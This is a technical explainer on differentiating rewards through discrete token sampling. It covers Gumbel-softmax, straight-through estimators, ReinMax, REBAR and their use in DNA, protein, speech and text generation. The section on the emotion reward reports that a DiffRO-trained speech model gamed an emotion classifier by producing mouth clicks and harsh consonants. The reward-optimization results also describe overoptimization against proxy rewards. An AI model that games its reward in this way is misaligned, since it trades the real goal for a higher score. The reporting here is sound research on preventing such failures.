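"Good" correctly scores 1 and "great" correctly scores 2. But the slope at "good" is $1-\pi$, or about $-2.1$, so the linear approximation predicts a score of $-1.1$ for "great". The straight line $1+x$ gives the same two scores as the wavy curve, so it has the same training loss.

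He and Wu's proof that no pathwise formula is exact for every reward relies on an extreme version of this. Their reward is a narrow, flat-topped bump that equals 1 at one possible value and 0 at all the others. Its slope is zero at every value the sampler can produce, so any formula that multiplies these slopes by weights gives zero. Yet the expected reward equals the probability of the value under the bump, which changes with $\theta$. The proof is for variables that take isolated values on a line, but the same construction works for embeddings, which are also isolated points.

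Trained networks are usually much smoother than these examples, and their slopes contain some information. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, tested this on language models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One method they compared gives the reward model an average of token embeddings for each blank, weighted by the generator's probabilities, and uses the gradient to adjust those probabilities. In one test, the best of four finished responses scored 3.95 on average, compared with 2.99 without gradients. The improvement was much smaller when a separate judge model scored the responses, from 4.15 to 4.22. Tejaswi and colleagues expect the gradient to be less reliable when the generator is uncertain, because the average is then further from every real token's embedding.

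There is no token 1% of the way from "good" to "great", so a text generator has to keep one word or jump to the other. Image latents are continuous, so we can move one slightly along the reward gradient, and the decoder produces a slightly different picture that the reward model can score. The gradient has to be accurate only over that short step, because we compute a new one from the new picture. An image reward model can still have spurious slopes, but the generator can follow them in small steps.

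### Mismatched vocabularies

Each family of language models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This hardly matters in reinforcement learning, because a program can convert the response to text and tokenize it again for the reward model. But the reward gradient has to go back to the generator's logits, and a token missing from the reward model's vocabulary has no embedding there. One tokenizer may also split a word that another keeps whole, so token positions in the two models don't match.

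The simplest solution is to use only reward models that share the generator's tokenizer. Hu and colleagues paired each generator with such a model, and *GRADE* (Nel, 2026), a method that makes every draw differentiable, has the same requirement. This rules out many reward models, including some that may judge the text better.

Tejaswi and colleagues also paired the generator LLaDA with two reward models whose vocabularies only partly matched its own, overlapping by 45% and 55%. They gave each missing token an embedding of zeros, so the reward gradient doesn't directly raise or lower its probability, although that probability still changes when those of other tokens do. Reward guidance still beat the best of four unguided responses in most comparisons. When they trained the generator on guided responses, the largest gain over reinforcement learning on one dataset was 0.52, compared with 0.90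 for a generator whose vocabulary matched. The two generators also differ in other ways, so the mismatch may explain only part of the difference.

### Stopping

Sampling the end-of-sequence token has the same zero derivative as sampling any other token, but it also sets the response's length. If the response ends after 50 tokens, position 51 has no embedding, so there is no gradient there for judging whether another sentence would have helped. The stopping point also determines the position from which the reward model takes its score.

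Length penalties contribute nothing to the gradient. If the reward subtracts 0.01 per token, a 400-token response loses 4 points, and small changes to its embeddings do not alter that penalty. Hu and colleagues note that the length-dependent terms in their reward are constant once the response is fixed. The reward gradient therefore does not push the generator toward shorter responses, even though the expected penalty depends smoothly on the probability of stopping at each position.

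### Graders without a score to differentiate

Unit tests and programs that check mathematical answers need finished text. Nel lists such rewards among the cases where PPO may still be better.

Some developers have a language model judge the response by writing a verdict, such as "yes" or "no". Sampling that verdict also blocks the gradient inside the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) avoids this by differentiating the log-probability of the verdict token with respect to the response's embeddings. This is straightforward if the judge gives its verdict immediately. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, a gradient computed with that reasoning fixed misses any effect that changing the response would have on the reasoning.

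### Gradients that still get through

Once the text is fixed, the calculation no longer includes sampling, and everything that remains is differentiable. Some methods therefore use the reward gradient at the tokens the generator produced, without backpropagating through the sampling step.

Backpropagation can also reach the weights directly if the reward itself depends on them. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained a model to write out its reasoning and then predict the answer from that reasoning alone. The reward compares the log-probability that this model gives the correct answer with the log-probability from a frozen copy, so it depends on the weights being trained. Writing $y$ for the reasoning, the gradient has two parts:

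$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)+\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

The first term accounts for changes in what the model writes, and Viteri and colleagues estimate it with a policy gradient. Ordinary backpropagation computes the second term, holding the reasoning fixed. When the reward model is separate and frozen, the second term is zero and only the first remains.

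### Why the score-function gradient still works

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) note in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* that the score-function gradient, which differentiates the text's probability, doesn't require backpropagation through the reward or the sample.

In the one-token example at $\theta=0$, the derivative of the log-probability is $0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Multiplying by the rewards gives 0.5 when the program draws A and 0 when it draws B. These average to 0.25, the correct slope. If we subtract the average reward of 0.5 as a baseline, both draws give 0.25, so the estimate has no noise. With long responses, the estimate is still noisy even with a baseline.

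The method also handles the effect of one token on the next. In the two-token example, responses that begin with A earn 0.9 on average and those that begin with B earn 0.2. The average estimate is

$$\tfrac12\,(0.9\times0.5)+\tfrac12\,(0.2\times(-0.5))=0.175,$$

which again matches the true slope. The reward of the finished response already includes whatever the first token did to the second, so nothing has to be differentiated through the second draw. The token that ends the response contributes a log-probability like any other, and this is how a length penalty can teach a model to stop sooner.

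## How do Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators get past the block?

The score-function gradient works for text because it never differentiates the sampling step. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a smooth approximation that backpropagation can pass through. The straight-through estimator uses the sampled token in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth function in the backward pass. Both usually give less noisy gradients than the score-function method, but the average of these gradients generally differs from the true gradient, sometimes by enough that training favors a worse token.

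### Separating the noise from the weights

The pathwise gradient needs a sample written as a function of the weights and of noise that doesn't depend on them. The Gumbel-max trick writes a token in this form. Let $\ell_i$ be the logit of token $i$. For every token in the vocabulary, the program draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, turns it into Gumbel noise $G_i$, and picks the token with the largest noisy logit:

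$$k=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+G_i),\qquad G_i=-\log(-\log u_i).$$

The double logarithm makes the probabilities come out right. The number $-\log u_i$ behaves like a random waiting time with a mean of 1, and

$$e^{-(\ell_i+G_i)}=\frac{-\log u_i}{e^{\ell_i}}.$$

The token with the largest noisy logit is therefore the one whose waiting time is shortest after we divide it by $e^{\ell_i}$. Token $i$'s event then occurs at rate $e^{\ell_i}$, so the probability that it comes first is its share of the total rate, $e^{\ell_i}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$, which is the softmax probability.

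Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their logits can be the logarithms of these probabilities, $-0.69$, $-1.20$ and $-1.61$. If the uniform draws are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the Gumbel noise is 0.09, 1.03 and 0.67, and the noisy logits are $-0.61$, $-0.17$ and $-0.94$. The program picks the second token, which has the largest noisy logit. All the randomness is now in the noise, but a small change in the logits still doesn't change the choice, so the derivative is still zero.

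### Replacing the maximum with a softmax

In 2016 two groups independently proposed a smooth substitute for the maximum. Jang and colleagues named it Gumbel-softmax, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, gave it the name in their title. Instead of one token, the program outputs a share for every token:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+G_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ell_j+G_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

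The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the shares come to a single choice. For the draw above, they are:

| Temperature | Shares of the three tokens | Slope of the second share with respect to its own logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.332, 0.347, 0.321 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.307, 0.473, 0.220 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.013, 0.987, 0.0005 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 (almost exactly) | about $10^{-17}$ |

At a low temperature, the sample is nearly a real token, but its slope is almost zero unless the two largest noisy logits nearly tie. At an exact tie between two tokens, the slope is $1/(4\tau)$, or 25 at a temperature of 0.01. The average gradient is noisy because it depends on these rare draws with very large slopes.

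The two-token generator from the previous section shows both effects. Token A earns 1, token B earns 0, and at $\theta=0$ the true slope of the expected reward is 0.25. If the reward of a mixture is simply A's share, the Gumbel-softmax estimate behaves as follows:

| Temperature | Average estimate (true value 0.25) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | less than 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
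| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 4.1 |

As the temperature falls, the bias disappears and the variance grows roughly as $1/(24\tau)$. Jang and colleagues usually compromised by starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training to a floor of 0.5. Maddison and colleagues kept the temperature fixed and found no important benefit from lowering it gradually.

### Inputs the models never met in training

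Given shares instead of a token, the reward model receives a soft token, a weighted mixture of the token embeddings $W_i$:

$$e=\sum_i y_i W_i.$$

The generator also takes this mixture as input when it computes the logits for the next position. Neither network was trained on mixtures, so its response to them is arbitrary, and errors at one position carry over into later ones.

Mixtures can also get rewards that no real output can. *REBAR* (Tucker, Mnih and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which the output $b$ is 0 or 1 and the loss is $(b-0.45)^2$. The loss is 0.2025 for 0 and 0.3025 for 1, so the best generator always outputs 0, but a mixture of 0.45 has a loss of zero. In the paper's experiment, training with the relaxation converged to a generator that still chose at random between 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature fixed this simple case.

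A soft token can also carry more information than a real one. A choice among 32,000 tokens conveys at most 15 bits, but a list of 32,000 shares can encode far more. Maddison and colleagues warn that a network may come to rely on this extra capacity and then perform much worse when it has to make discrete choices. As a conservative guideline for $n$ options, they suggest a temperature of at most $1/(n-1)$, below which the distribution of shares has no peak at a mixture. For 32,000 tokens, that limit is about 0.00003. At a temperature of 0.00003, the variance in the two-token example would be about 1,300.

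### Real tokens forward, a soft gradient backward

The straight-through estimator avoids soft tokens in the forward pass. Let $z$ be the real token written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The program passes on

$$z+y-\mathrm{stopgrad}(y).$$

In the forward pass the two copies of $y$ cancel, so the reward model scores a real token. In the backward pass the stop-gradient blocks the second copy and $z$ has no derivative, so only the gradient of $y$ remains. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), Bengio, Léonard and Courville described the estimator for neurons that output 0 or 1 and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

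There are two common choices for $y$. The plain version uses the softmax probabilities $p$ without noise. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses the Gumbel-softmax shares, computed from the same noise that picked the token. Writing $\nabla r(z)$ for the reward gradient at the real token, the two estimates are

$$\nabla r(z)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{softmax}(\ell)}{\partial \ell}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla r(z)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((\ell+G)/\tau\big)}{\partial \ell}.$$

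Using real tokens gives up a theoretical guarantee. The ordinary Gumbel-softmax gradient is biased for text, but it is an unbiased gradient of the average reward of token mixtures, so training with it still optimizes a definite objective. Maddison and colleagues point out that nobody had shown straight-through estimators to be unbiased for any objective.

Relaxations didn't reliably beat well-tuned score-function methods, even in early tests on small networks that compressed images of handwritten digits into discrete codes and reconstructed them. Jang and colleagues reported a loss of 101.5 for Gumbel-softmax, 107.8 for its straight-through version, 110.9 for the plain straight-through estimator and 110.6 for a score-function gradient. In Maddison and colleagues' experiments, a score-function method with learned baselines had a lower loss than the relaxation on a two-layer linear model (92.9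 compared with 102.1), but a slightly higher one on a nonlinear model (88.4 compared with 87.9).

### Two reward models that agree on every token

If the three tokens from earlier, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, have rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the expected reward is 0.9. The true gradient for each logit is the token's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds 0.9, so the gradient is $(0.05,\,-0.27,\,0.22)$. Training should mainly raise the third token's logit, since that token has the highest reward.

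Now use the plain straight-through estimator. It needs the slope of the reward at a real token, so the reward has to be defined for mixtures too. Suppose first that the reward is linear between tokens:

$$r(y)=\sum_i r_i\,y_i.$$

The slope is then $(1,0,2)$ everywhere, and the estimator returns the true gradient on every draw, without any noise.

Suppose instead that

$$r(y)=\sum_i r_i\,y_i^2.$$

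This also gives 1, 0 and 2 for the three real tokens, so no test on real text could tell the two reward models apart. But the slope at the first token is now $(2,0,0)$, the slope at the second is zero, and the slope at the third is $(0,0,4)$. Multiplying each by the softmax derivatives gives:

| Token drawn | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) |
| Second | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0) |
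| Third | 0.2 | (−0.4, −0.24, 0.64) |
| Average | | (0.17, −0.198, 0.028) |

Training now raises the first token six times as fast as the third, and using more samples would reduce the noise in the estimate but not its bias. The average is the exact gradient of $\sum_i r_i p_i^2$. Following it from this starting point leads to a generator that always outputs the first token and gets a reward of 1, when it could get 2.

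The estimator fails because it uses the slope at one token to predict the reward of another. The slope at the first token predicts that switching to either of the other two tokens would lower the reward by 2. Switching to the second actually lowers it by 1, and switching to the third raises it by 1.

Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true gradient depends only on the rewards of real tokens, while these estimators also depend on how the reward is defined between those tokens. Different definitions therefore give different gradient estimates. Gumbel-softmax directly uses the reward of token mixtures, which never occur in real text. The straight-through estimator uses the slope of the reward at a real token, which depends on the reward of mixtures very close to that token.

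### Averaging over the noise

Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, reduce the variance without changing the average. Many different noise draws lead to the same token, but straight-through Gumbel-softmax uses the softmax derivative from only one of them. Their method, Gumbel-Rao, first draws the token, then draws $M$ sets of noise that would all have produced it, and averages the derivatives:

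$$\nabla r(z)\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((\ell+G^{(m)})/\tau\big)}{\partial\ell}.$$

The reward model still runs only once, because the token doesn't change. In the two-token example at a temperature of 0.1, 100 sets of noise would reduce the variance from 0.35 to 0.0035. That is the ideal case, where all the variance comes from the Gumbel noise, but in general the variance due to the choice of token remains. Paulus and colleagues found the method most useful at low temperatures and with small batches. It doesn't reduce the bias at a given temperature, but it makes it practical to use lower temperatures, which have less bias.

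### ReinMax: using the slope at both ends

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, reduce the bias instead. They start from an exact formula for the gradient with respect to the logit of token $k$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_k}=p_k\sum_i p_i\,(r_k-r_i).$$

They prove that the plain straight-through estimator, on average, replaces each difference $r_k-r_i$ with a prediction from the slope at token $i$, which is Euler's method. Heun's method is more accurate because it averages the slopes at the two ends. In the quadratic example, the slope at the first token predicts that switching to the third loses 2, the slope at the third predicts a gain of 4, and the average of the two predictions is the correct gain of 1.

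ReinMax gets this average from a single backward pass per sample. Over many samples, each token serves sometimes as the start of a comparison and sometimes as its end. In the compact form that Gourevitch and colleagues give, with $C=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ for the softmax derivatives, the two estimators are

$$\text{straight-through: } C\,\nabla r(z),\qquad \text{ReinMax: } \tfrac12\big[C+(z-p)(z-p)^\top\big]\nabla r(z).$$

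ReinMax is exact on average for any quadratic reward, so it corrects the three-token example, but with more noise:

| Estimator, quadratic reward | Average | Variance for the third logit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | (0.17, −0.198, 0.028) | 0.10 |
| ReinMax | (0.05, −0.27, 0.22) | 0.48 |
| Score-function, no baseline | (0.05, −0.27, 0.22) | 0.48 |
| Score-function, mean reward subtracted | (0.05, −0.27, 0.22) | 0.12 |

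The second and third rows match because, for this reward, ReinMax gives the same estimate as the plain score-function gradient on every draw. The reward gradient brings no benefit here, and a simple baseline does better. With other rewards, the two estimates differ.

ReinMax can still go wrong when the reward isn't quadratic. In the previous section's wavy reward, "good" scores 1 and "great" scores 2, but the slope at both words is about $-2.1$. Averaging the two slopes therefore predicts that changing "good" to "great" lowers the reward by about 2.1, when it actually raises it by 1.

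The extra noise also appears in trained networks. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator on a small image model. They traced the difference to the terms in ReinMax that depend on the sampled token. Their two variants, ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV, use Gumbel-Rao's averaging to reduce this noise. Both have more bias than ReinMax in practice, but the image models trained better with them.

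### Using mixtures only to cancel noise

REBAR, the method of Tucker and colleagues, removes the bias by starting from the score-function gradient and using the relaxation only to reduce its variance. The relaxation supplies a control variate, a quantity that rises and falls with the gradient estimate. REBAR subtracts this quantity from the estimate, then adds back its average. If the control variate and the estimate have a correlation of 0.9, subtracting the best multiple of the control variate removes 81% of the variance.

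REBAR uses two soft samples. One, $y$, comes from the noise that picked the token $z$. The other, $\tilde y$, comes from fresh noise that would have picked the same token. The estimate is

$$\big[r(z)-\eta\,r(\tilde y)\big]\nabla_\theta\log p(z)+\eta\,\nabla_\theta r(y)-\eta\,\nabla_\theta r(\tilde y),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta=0$, this is plain REINFORCE. Otherwise, a soft score close to the real one makes the bracket small, and the last two terms restore on average what the subtraction removed. Misleading scores for mixtures can now add noise but can't change the average. The estimate is unbiased at every temperature, so the program can adjust the temperature during training to minimize the variance.

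REBAR takes about twice the computation per step. Long texts are a bigger problem because its version for a chain of dependent choices needs a separate pass through the network for each choice, or 500 passes for a 500-token response. Tucker and colleagues discuss alternatives that avoid the repeated passes.

REBAR still has to run the reward model on mixtures. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) calls the model's output on these "essentially undefined behavior". The paper's method, RELAX, replaces the reward model's scores for mixtures with those of a separate network, trained to minimize the gradient's variance. The gradient estimate is unbiased whatever this network outputs. RELAX also works when the reward has no derivative, as with unit tests, because it differentiates only the extra network. But gradients from that network contain only what it has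 learned from the rewards of sampled outputs.

### Picking a token by diffusion

Gourevitch and colleagues' method, REDGE, replaces the Gumbel noise with a small diffusion process. It starts from a vector of Gaussian noise, with one number per token, and removes the noise in a few DDIM steps until the vector is close to one-hot. This takes no trained network, because the best guess at the clean vector has an exact formula. With $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the proportions of signal and noise, as in the image models, it is

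$$\hat x_0=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\ell+\frac{a_t}{b_t^2}\,x_t\Big).$$

At pure noise, $a_t$ is zero and the guess equals the softmax probabilities, so REDGE with a single step is the straight-through estimator. With more steps, the noise level at the start of the last step acts as a temperature. If that noise level is very low, nearly every starting vector ends at a single token and the gradient vanishes, as it does with Gumbel-softmax at low temperatures.

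Gourevitch and colleagues used the estimators to steer pretrained generators by adjusting the logits separately for each output. One generator filled in Sudoku grids, with a penalty for broken rules. A barely trained version solved about 1% of puzzles without guidance, 89% with REDGE, and a percentage in the mid-80s with the best older estimators. The plain straight-through estimator did substantially worse. They also steered an image generator that chooses among 16,384 discrete codes, using CLIP score as the reward. There, the straight-through estimator did about as well as REDGE, and ReinMax did much worse than both. ReinMax has no bias on the Sudoku penalty because the penalty is quadratic, but it may be biased with CLIP, which is a deep network. The best estimator seems to depend on the shape of the reward between tokens, which is hard to know in advance for a reward model.

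### Communication games and text GANs

Some of the first tests on sequences used games in which two networks invent a language. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), a sender described an image in up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a receiver picked that image out of 128. When the networks were trained with soft tokens, the success rate dropped by up to 20% once the sender had to use real symbols. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax removed this mismatch between training and use. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates, although it did better when messages had only one symbol. After 400 updates, the straight-through gradient pointed less than 90 degrees away from the true one more than 99% of the time. Unlike a frozen reward model, the receiver was learning from the sender's messages throughout. *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and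 colleagues, 2019), a later toolkit for such games, offers both REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax and describes both as widely adopted.

In text GANs, the generator learns from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, as described in the previous section. *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) proposed passing this gradient through Gumbel-softmax, while many other groups used reinforcement learning. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) found that ordinary language models, trained to predict the next token, reliably beat text GANs on quality and diversity once the sampling temperature was tuned. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap but didn't match ordinary training on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts real text. Adversarial training was more useful when added to ordinary training. Zhu (2020), in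 *Boosting Naturalness of Language in Task-oriented Dialogues via Adversarial Training*, used straight-through Gumbel-softmax to improve replies about restaurants. Similarity to human replies, measured by BLEU, rose from 0.753 to 0.831, compared with 0.796 for a reinforcement learning version. Zhu first trained the generator on human replies alone for two epochs, and kept the loss from that training throughout. Without this two-epoch warm-up, the score was 0.782.

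## What happened when they were tried on token sequences?

Relaxations have worked best on DNA, proteins and speech, where the vocabulary is small and researchers could check the results independently of the training reward. The experiments on ordinary text are small and provide much weaker evidence. Most recent work on language models still uses policy gradients.

### DNA and proteins

DRAKES, which Wang, Uehara and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the closest equivalent of DRaFT for discrete sequences. It fine-tunes a masked diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps. At each step, the model randomly draws whether each position stays blank or becomes a particular letter. DRAKES replaces this draw with Gumbel-softmax, so a position can be 60% blank, 30% G and 10% A, and the network takes that mixture as its next input. Only the last step uses the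 straight-through version, which lets the reward model score real letters, and this improved the results.

The optimum of the KL-penalized training objective is the reweighted pretrained distribution $p^*$. Image models can miss this optimum because the penalty doesn't change how often the sampler draws each starting noise. DRAKES avoids this problem because it starts every sequence from the same row of blanks. But it optimizes the objective with a biased gradient, so the proof that the optimum is $p^*$ doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

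The main test was to design 200-letter enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on, for a line of human liver cells. Wang, Uehara and colleagues split about 700,000 measured sequences by chromosome and trained an activity predictor on each half. One predictor supplied the reward and the other evaluated the designs. A separate classifier estimated whether the DNA would be accessible in the cell, as an active enhancer should be. They also compared the frequencies of three-letter combinations in the designs with those in the most active natural sequences.

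| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible (%) | Three-letter correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.17 | 1.5 | −0.06 |
| Best guided sampling, no training | 4.64 | 45.3 | 0.85 |
| DRAKES, no KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5 | 0.31 |
| DRAKES, gradient through 25 steps | 6.17 | 95.9 | 0.57 |
| DRAKES, 50 steps (main version) | 5.61 | 92.5 | 0.89 |
| DRAKES, 75 steps | 4.61 | 52.8 | 0.24 |

Removing the KL penalty raised predicted activity but lowered the other two measures, which is the usual pattern of overoptimization. The second activity predictor didn't reveal the overoptimization, because different chromosomes contain similar sequences and the two predictors share many of their errors.

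The method can differentiate the whole chain, but the main version passed the gradient through only 50 of the 128 sampling steps. Going back 75 steps made all three measures worse. Long chains caused similar problems in image models, and with token sequences each extra step also adds another relaxed draw.

For proteins, the model had to generate a stable amino acid sequence that would fold into a given shape. A sequence counted as a success if one network predicted improved stability and another predicted a fold close to the target. DRAKES raised the success rate from 34.4% to 78.6%, compared with 63.6% for the best guided sampling method. Without the KL penalty, every sequence had a good stability score, but only 34.1% were predicted to fold correctly. The penalized model kept nearly all of the original model's diversity. These results all come from computer models, and Wang, Uehara and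 colleagues leave laboratory tests to future work.

### A policy gradient on the same DNA task

In *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, Zekri and Boullé (2025) object that DRAKES requires a differentiable reward and uses too much memory at scale. Their alternative, SEPO, is a policy-gradient method in the style of PPO and GRPO, and needs only the reward's value.

On the enhancer task, SEPO reached a predicted activity of 7.55, with 99.5% of sequences accessible and a three-letter correlation of 0.50. Additional corrective sampling steps raised these figures to 7.64, 99.9% and 0.64. Sequences from the main version of DRAKES still resemble natural enhancers more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. Zekri and Boullé argue that this correlation reflects low-level similarity and matters less than function.

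The 25-step version of DRAKES makes a fairer comparison, because it gave up some resemblance for more activity. SEPO with corrective steps beat both this version and DRAKES without a KL penalty on all three measures. So a reward gradient gave no clear advantage here, even though the reward was differentiable and there were only four letters. However, SEPO has to draw extra samples to estimate probabilities that the model doesn't provide directly.

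### Speech tokens

Many text-to-speech systems contain a language model that generates speech tokens instead of words. In Alibaba's CosyVoice 2, the language model has a vocabulary of 6,561 speech tokens and generates 25 of them for each second of speech. A flow-matching model and a vocoder then turn the tokens into sound.

Gao, Du and Zhang (2025), in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, trained a speech recognizer that takes these tokens as input, so training doesn't have to produce any audio. Their method, DiffRO, generates the tokens with Gumbel-softmax and maximizes the recognizer's log-probability of the text that the system was supposed to speak:

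$$R=\log P_{\text{recognizer}}(\text{text}\mid\text{speech tokens}).$$

The correct answer is the input text, so this reward needs no human comparisons. It also provides information about every word, whereas a preference model gives a single judgment of the whole output.

DiffRO cut the word error rate from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. Starting from a model fine-tuned on five speakers, it reached 1.09% in Chinese and 2.57% in English, compared with 1.27% and 3.28% for DPO. Other recognizers measured these errors from the finished audio, so the improvement isn't limited to the network that supplied the reward.

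The emotion results are weaker evidence. DiffRO raised the share of sad Chinese sentences that a classifier recognized as sad from 52% to 76%, and the system learned to add laughter and sobs. But the same classifier had labelled the training data for the emotion reward, so the increase may partly reflect the classifier's own errors.

Another experiment shows the drawback of scoring tokens instead of sound. Gao, Du and Zhang trained the system to produce speech with a quality rating of 2 out of 5. The reward model's rating of the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate rating of the audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The flow-matching model and vocoder were trained on clean recordings, so they removed most of the noise that the language model had learned to produce.

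### DiffRO against GRPO

*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffRO with GRPO on CosyVoice 2. Both methods trained the model on recognition accuracy. The speaker similarity score measures how well the output preserves the intended voice.

| Training | Chinese errors (%) | English errors (%) | Speaker similarity, Chinese | Speaker similarity, English |
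|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.6 | 70.9 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 5.69 | 77.0 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 5.97 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| Both | 3.78 | 6.24 | 77.0 | 70.1 |
| Both, filtered | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Both, filtered, with duration reward | 3.33 | 5.28 | 77.4 | 70.4 |

In one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of gradient on the same reward, DiffRO made fewer errors than GRPO but lost more speaker similarity. For each point of error removed, it lost about as much similarity as GRPO in Chinese and less in English, so the results don't suggest that the reward gradient does more damage for the same gain. GRPO also deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO remained stable.

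Adding the two losses made the results worse than DiffRO alone. Some sampled sequences repeated tokens and never reached a stop token, and applying the reward gradient to them was harmful. The recognizer's gradient can change the tokens in such a sequence but gives no direct signal to end the sequence. The filtered version therefore applies DiffRO only to samples with a positive advantage.

Speech systems trained for recognition accuracy also tend to speak more slowly, because slow speech is easier to recognize. Gao, Li and colleagues discouraged this with a reward for staying near the group's median length. Length has no useful gradient, so they optimized this reward with GRPO.

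*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a large speech system that uses the same combination. Its GRPO rewards cover accuracy, duration, diversity and rhythm, and a DiffRO term applies only to samples with non-negative advantages. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) describes a system that uses GRPO alone, with a separate service that scores the decoded audio and passes no gradient back. This setup can reward speaker similarity in the audio, which DiffRO's token-based reward can't measure directly.

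### When the emotion reward went wrong

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that a speech model trained with DiffRO learned to exploit the emotion classifier by producing mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the reward but made the speech worse. They argue that the direct gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model.

RRPO keeps DiffRO's optimizer and fine-tunes the reward model to make it harder to exploit. The fine-tuning uses 10,000 human-labelled recordings of one Mandarin speaker and adds three safeguards:

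- Label smoothing replaces a target of 100% for the correct emotion with about 92%, spreading the rest over the other four emotions.
- Mixup overlays part of one recording's features on another's and adjusts the target to match, so that the classifier's output changes more gradually between examples.
- Adversarial training shifts the classifier's internal features in the direction that most increases its error, then trains it to give the right answer anyway.

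Label smoothing may also limit the speech model directly. In the paper's formula, the reward is the negative of the smoothed loss, so raising the classifier's confidence above 92% would lower the reward. ReFL's threshold similarly removes the incentive to push a good picture's score higher.

Twenty native speakers rated 50 test sentences per system on a scale from 1 to 5.

| System | Emotional expression | Naturalness |
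|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Fine-tuned on the recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

DiffRO scored higher than the fine-tuned system on emotion but 0.11 lower on naturalness. That drop is within the combined margin of error of about 0.15, so the ratings alone don't establish that DiffRO made the speech less natural. RRPO scored 0.20 higher than DiffRO on naturalness, which is a more convincing difference.

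It is less clear which part of RRPO was responsible. Its reward model, unlike DiffRO's, had trained on labelled recordings of the target speaker. The reward model's accuracy on one Mandarin emotion dataset rose from 64.4% to 72.8% after fine-tuning with label smoothing and to 82.3% with mixup, then slipped to 81.7% with adversarial training. The study has no result for fine-tuning without any of these techniques, so the first increase could have come from the new data. It also didn't include a policy-gradient method trained on the flawed classifier, so it shows that DiffRO can hack a weak reward model, but not that GRPO would have hacked it less.

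### GRADE: positive film reviews

Nel tested the approach on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters. The model received the opening of a film review from the IMDB dataset and wrote up to 64 more tokens. The reward came from a classifier that judged whether the review was positive. The classifier was a frozen copy of the same language model with a small trained layer on top, so the two shared a vocabulary.

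GRADE keeps only the 256 tokens with the highest logits at each position. For a 64-token response, it stores 16,384 shares instead of the nearly 10 million that Qwen3's full vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens would require. The plain version feeds soft tokens to both models. GRADE-STE is the straight-through version.

| Method | Test reward | Gradient variance, as reported | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
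| GRADE, soft tokens | 0.590 ± 0.393 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 ± 0.344 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 ± 0.378 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 ± 0.313 | – | 1.5 hours |

GRADE-STE scored highest by a wide margin. With 25,000 test reviews, random variation in the reviews chosen can't explain the gap. But Nel doesn't report repeated training runs. The significance tests compare rewards from successive steps late in one run, which don't show how much another run would differ.

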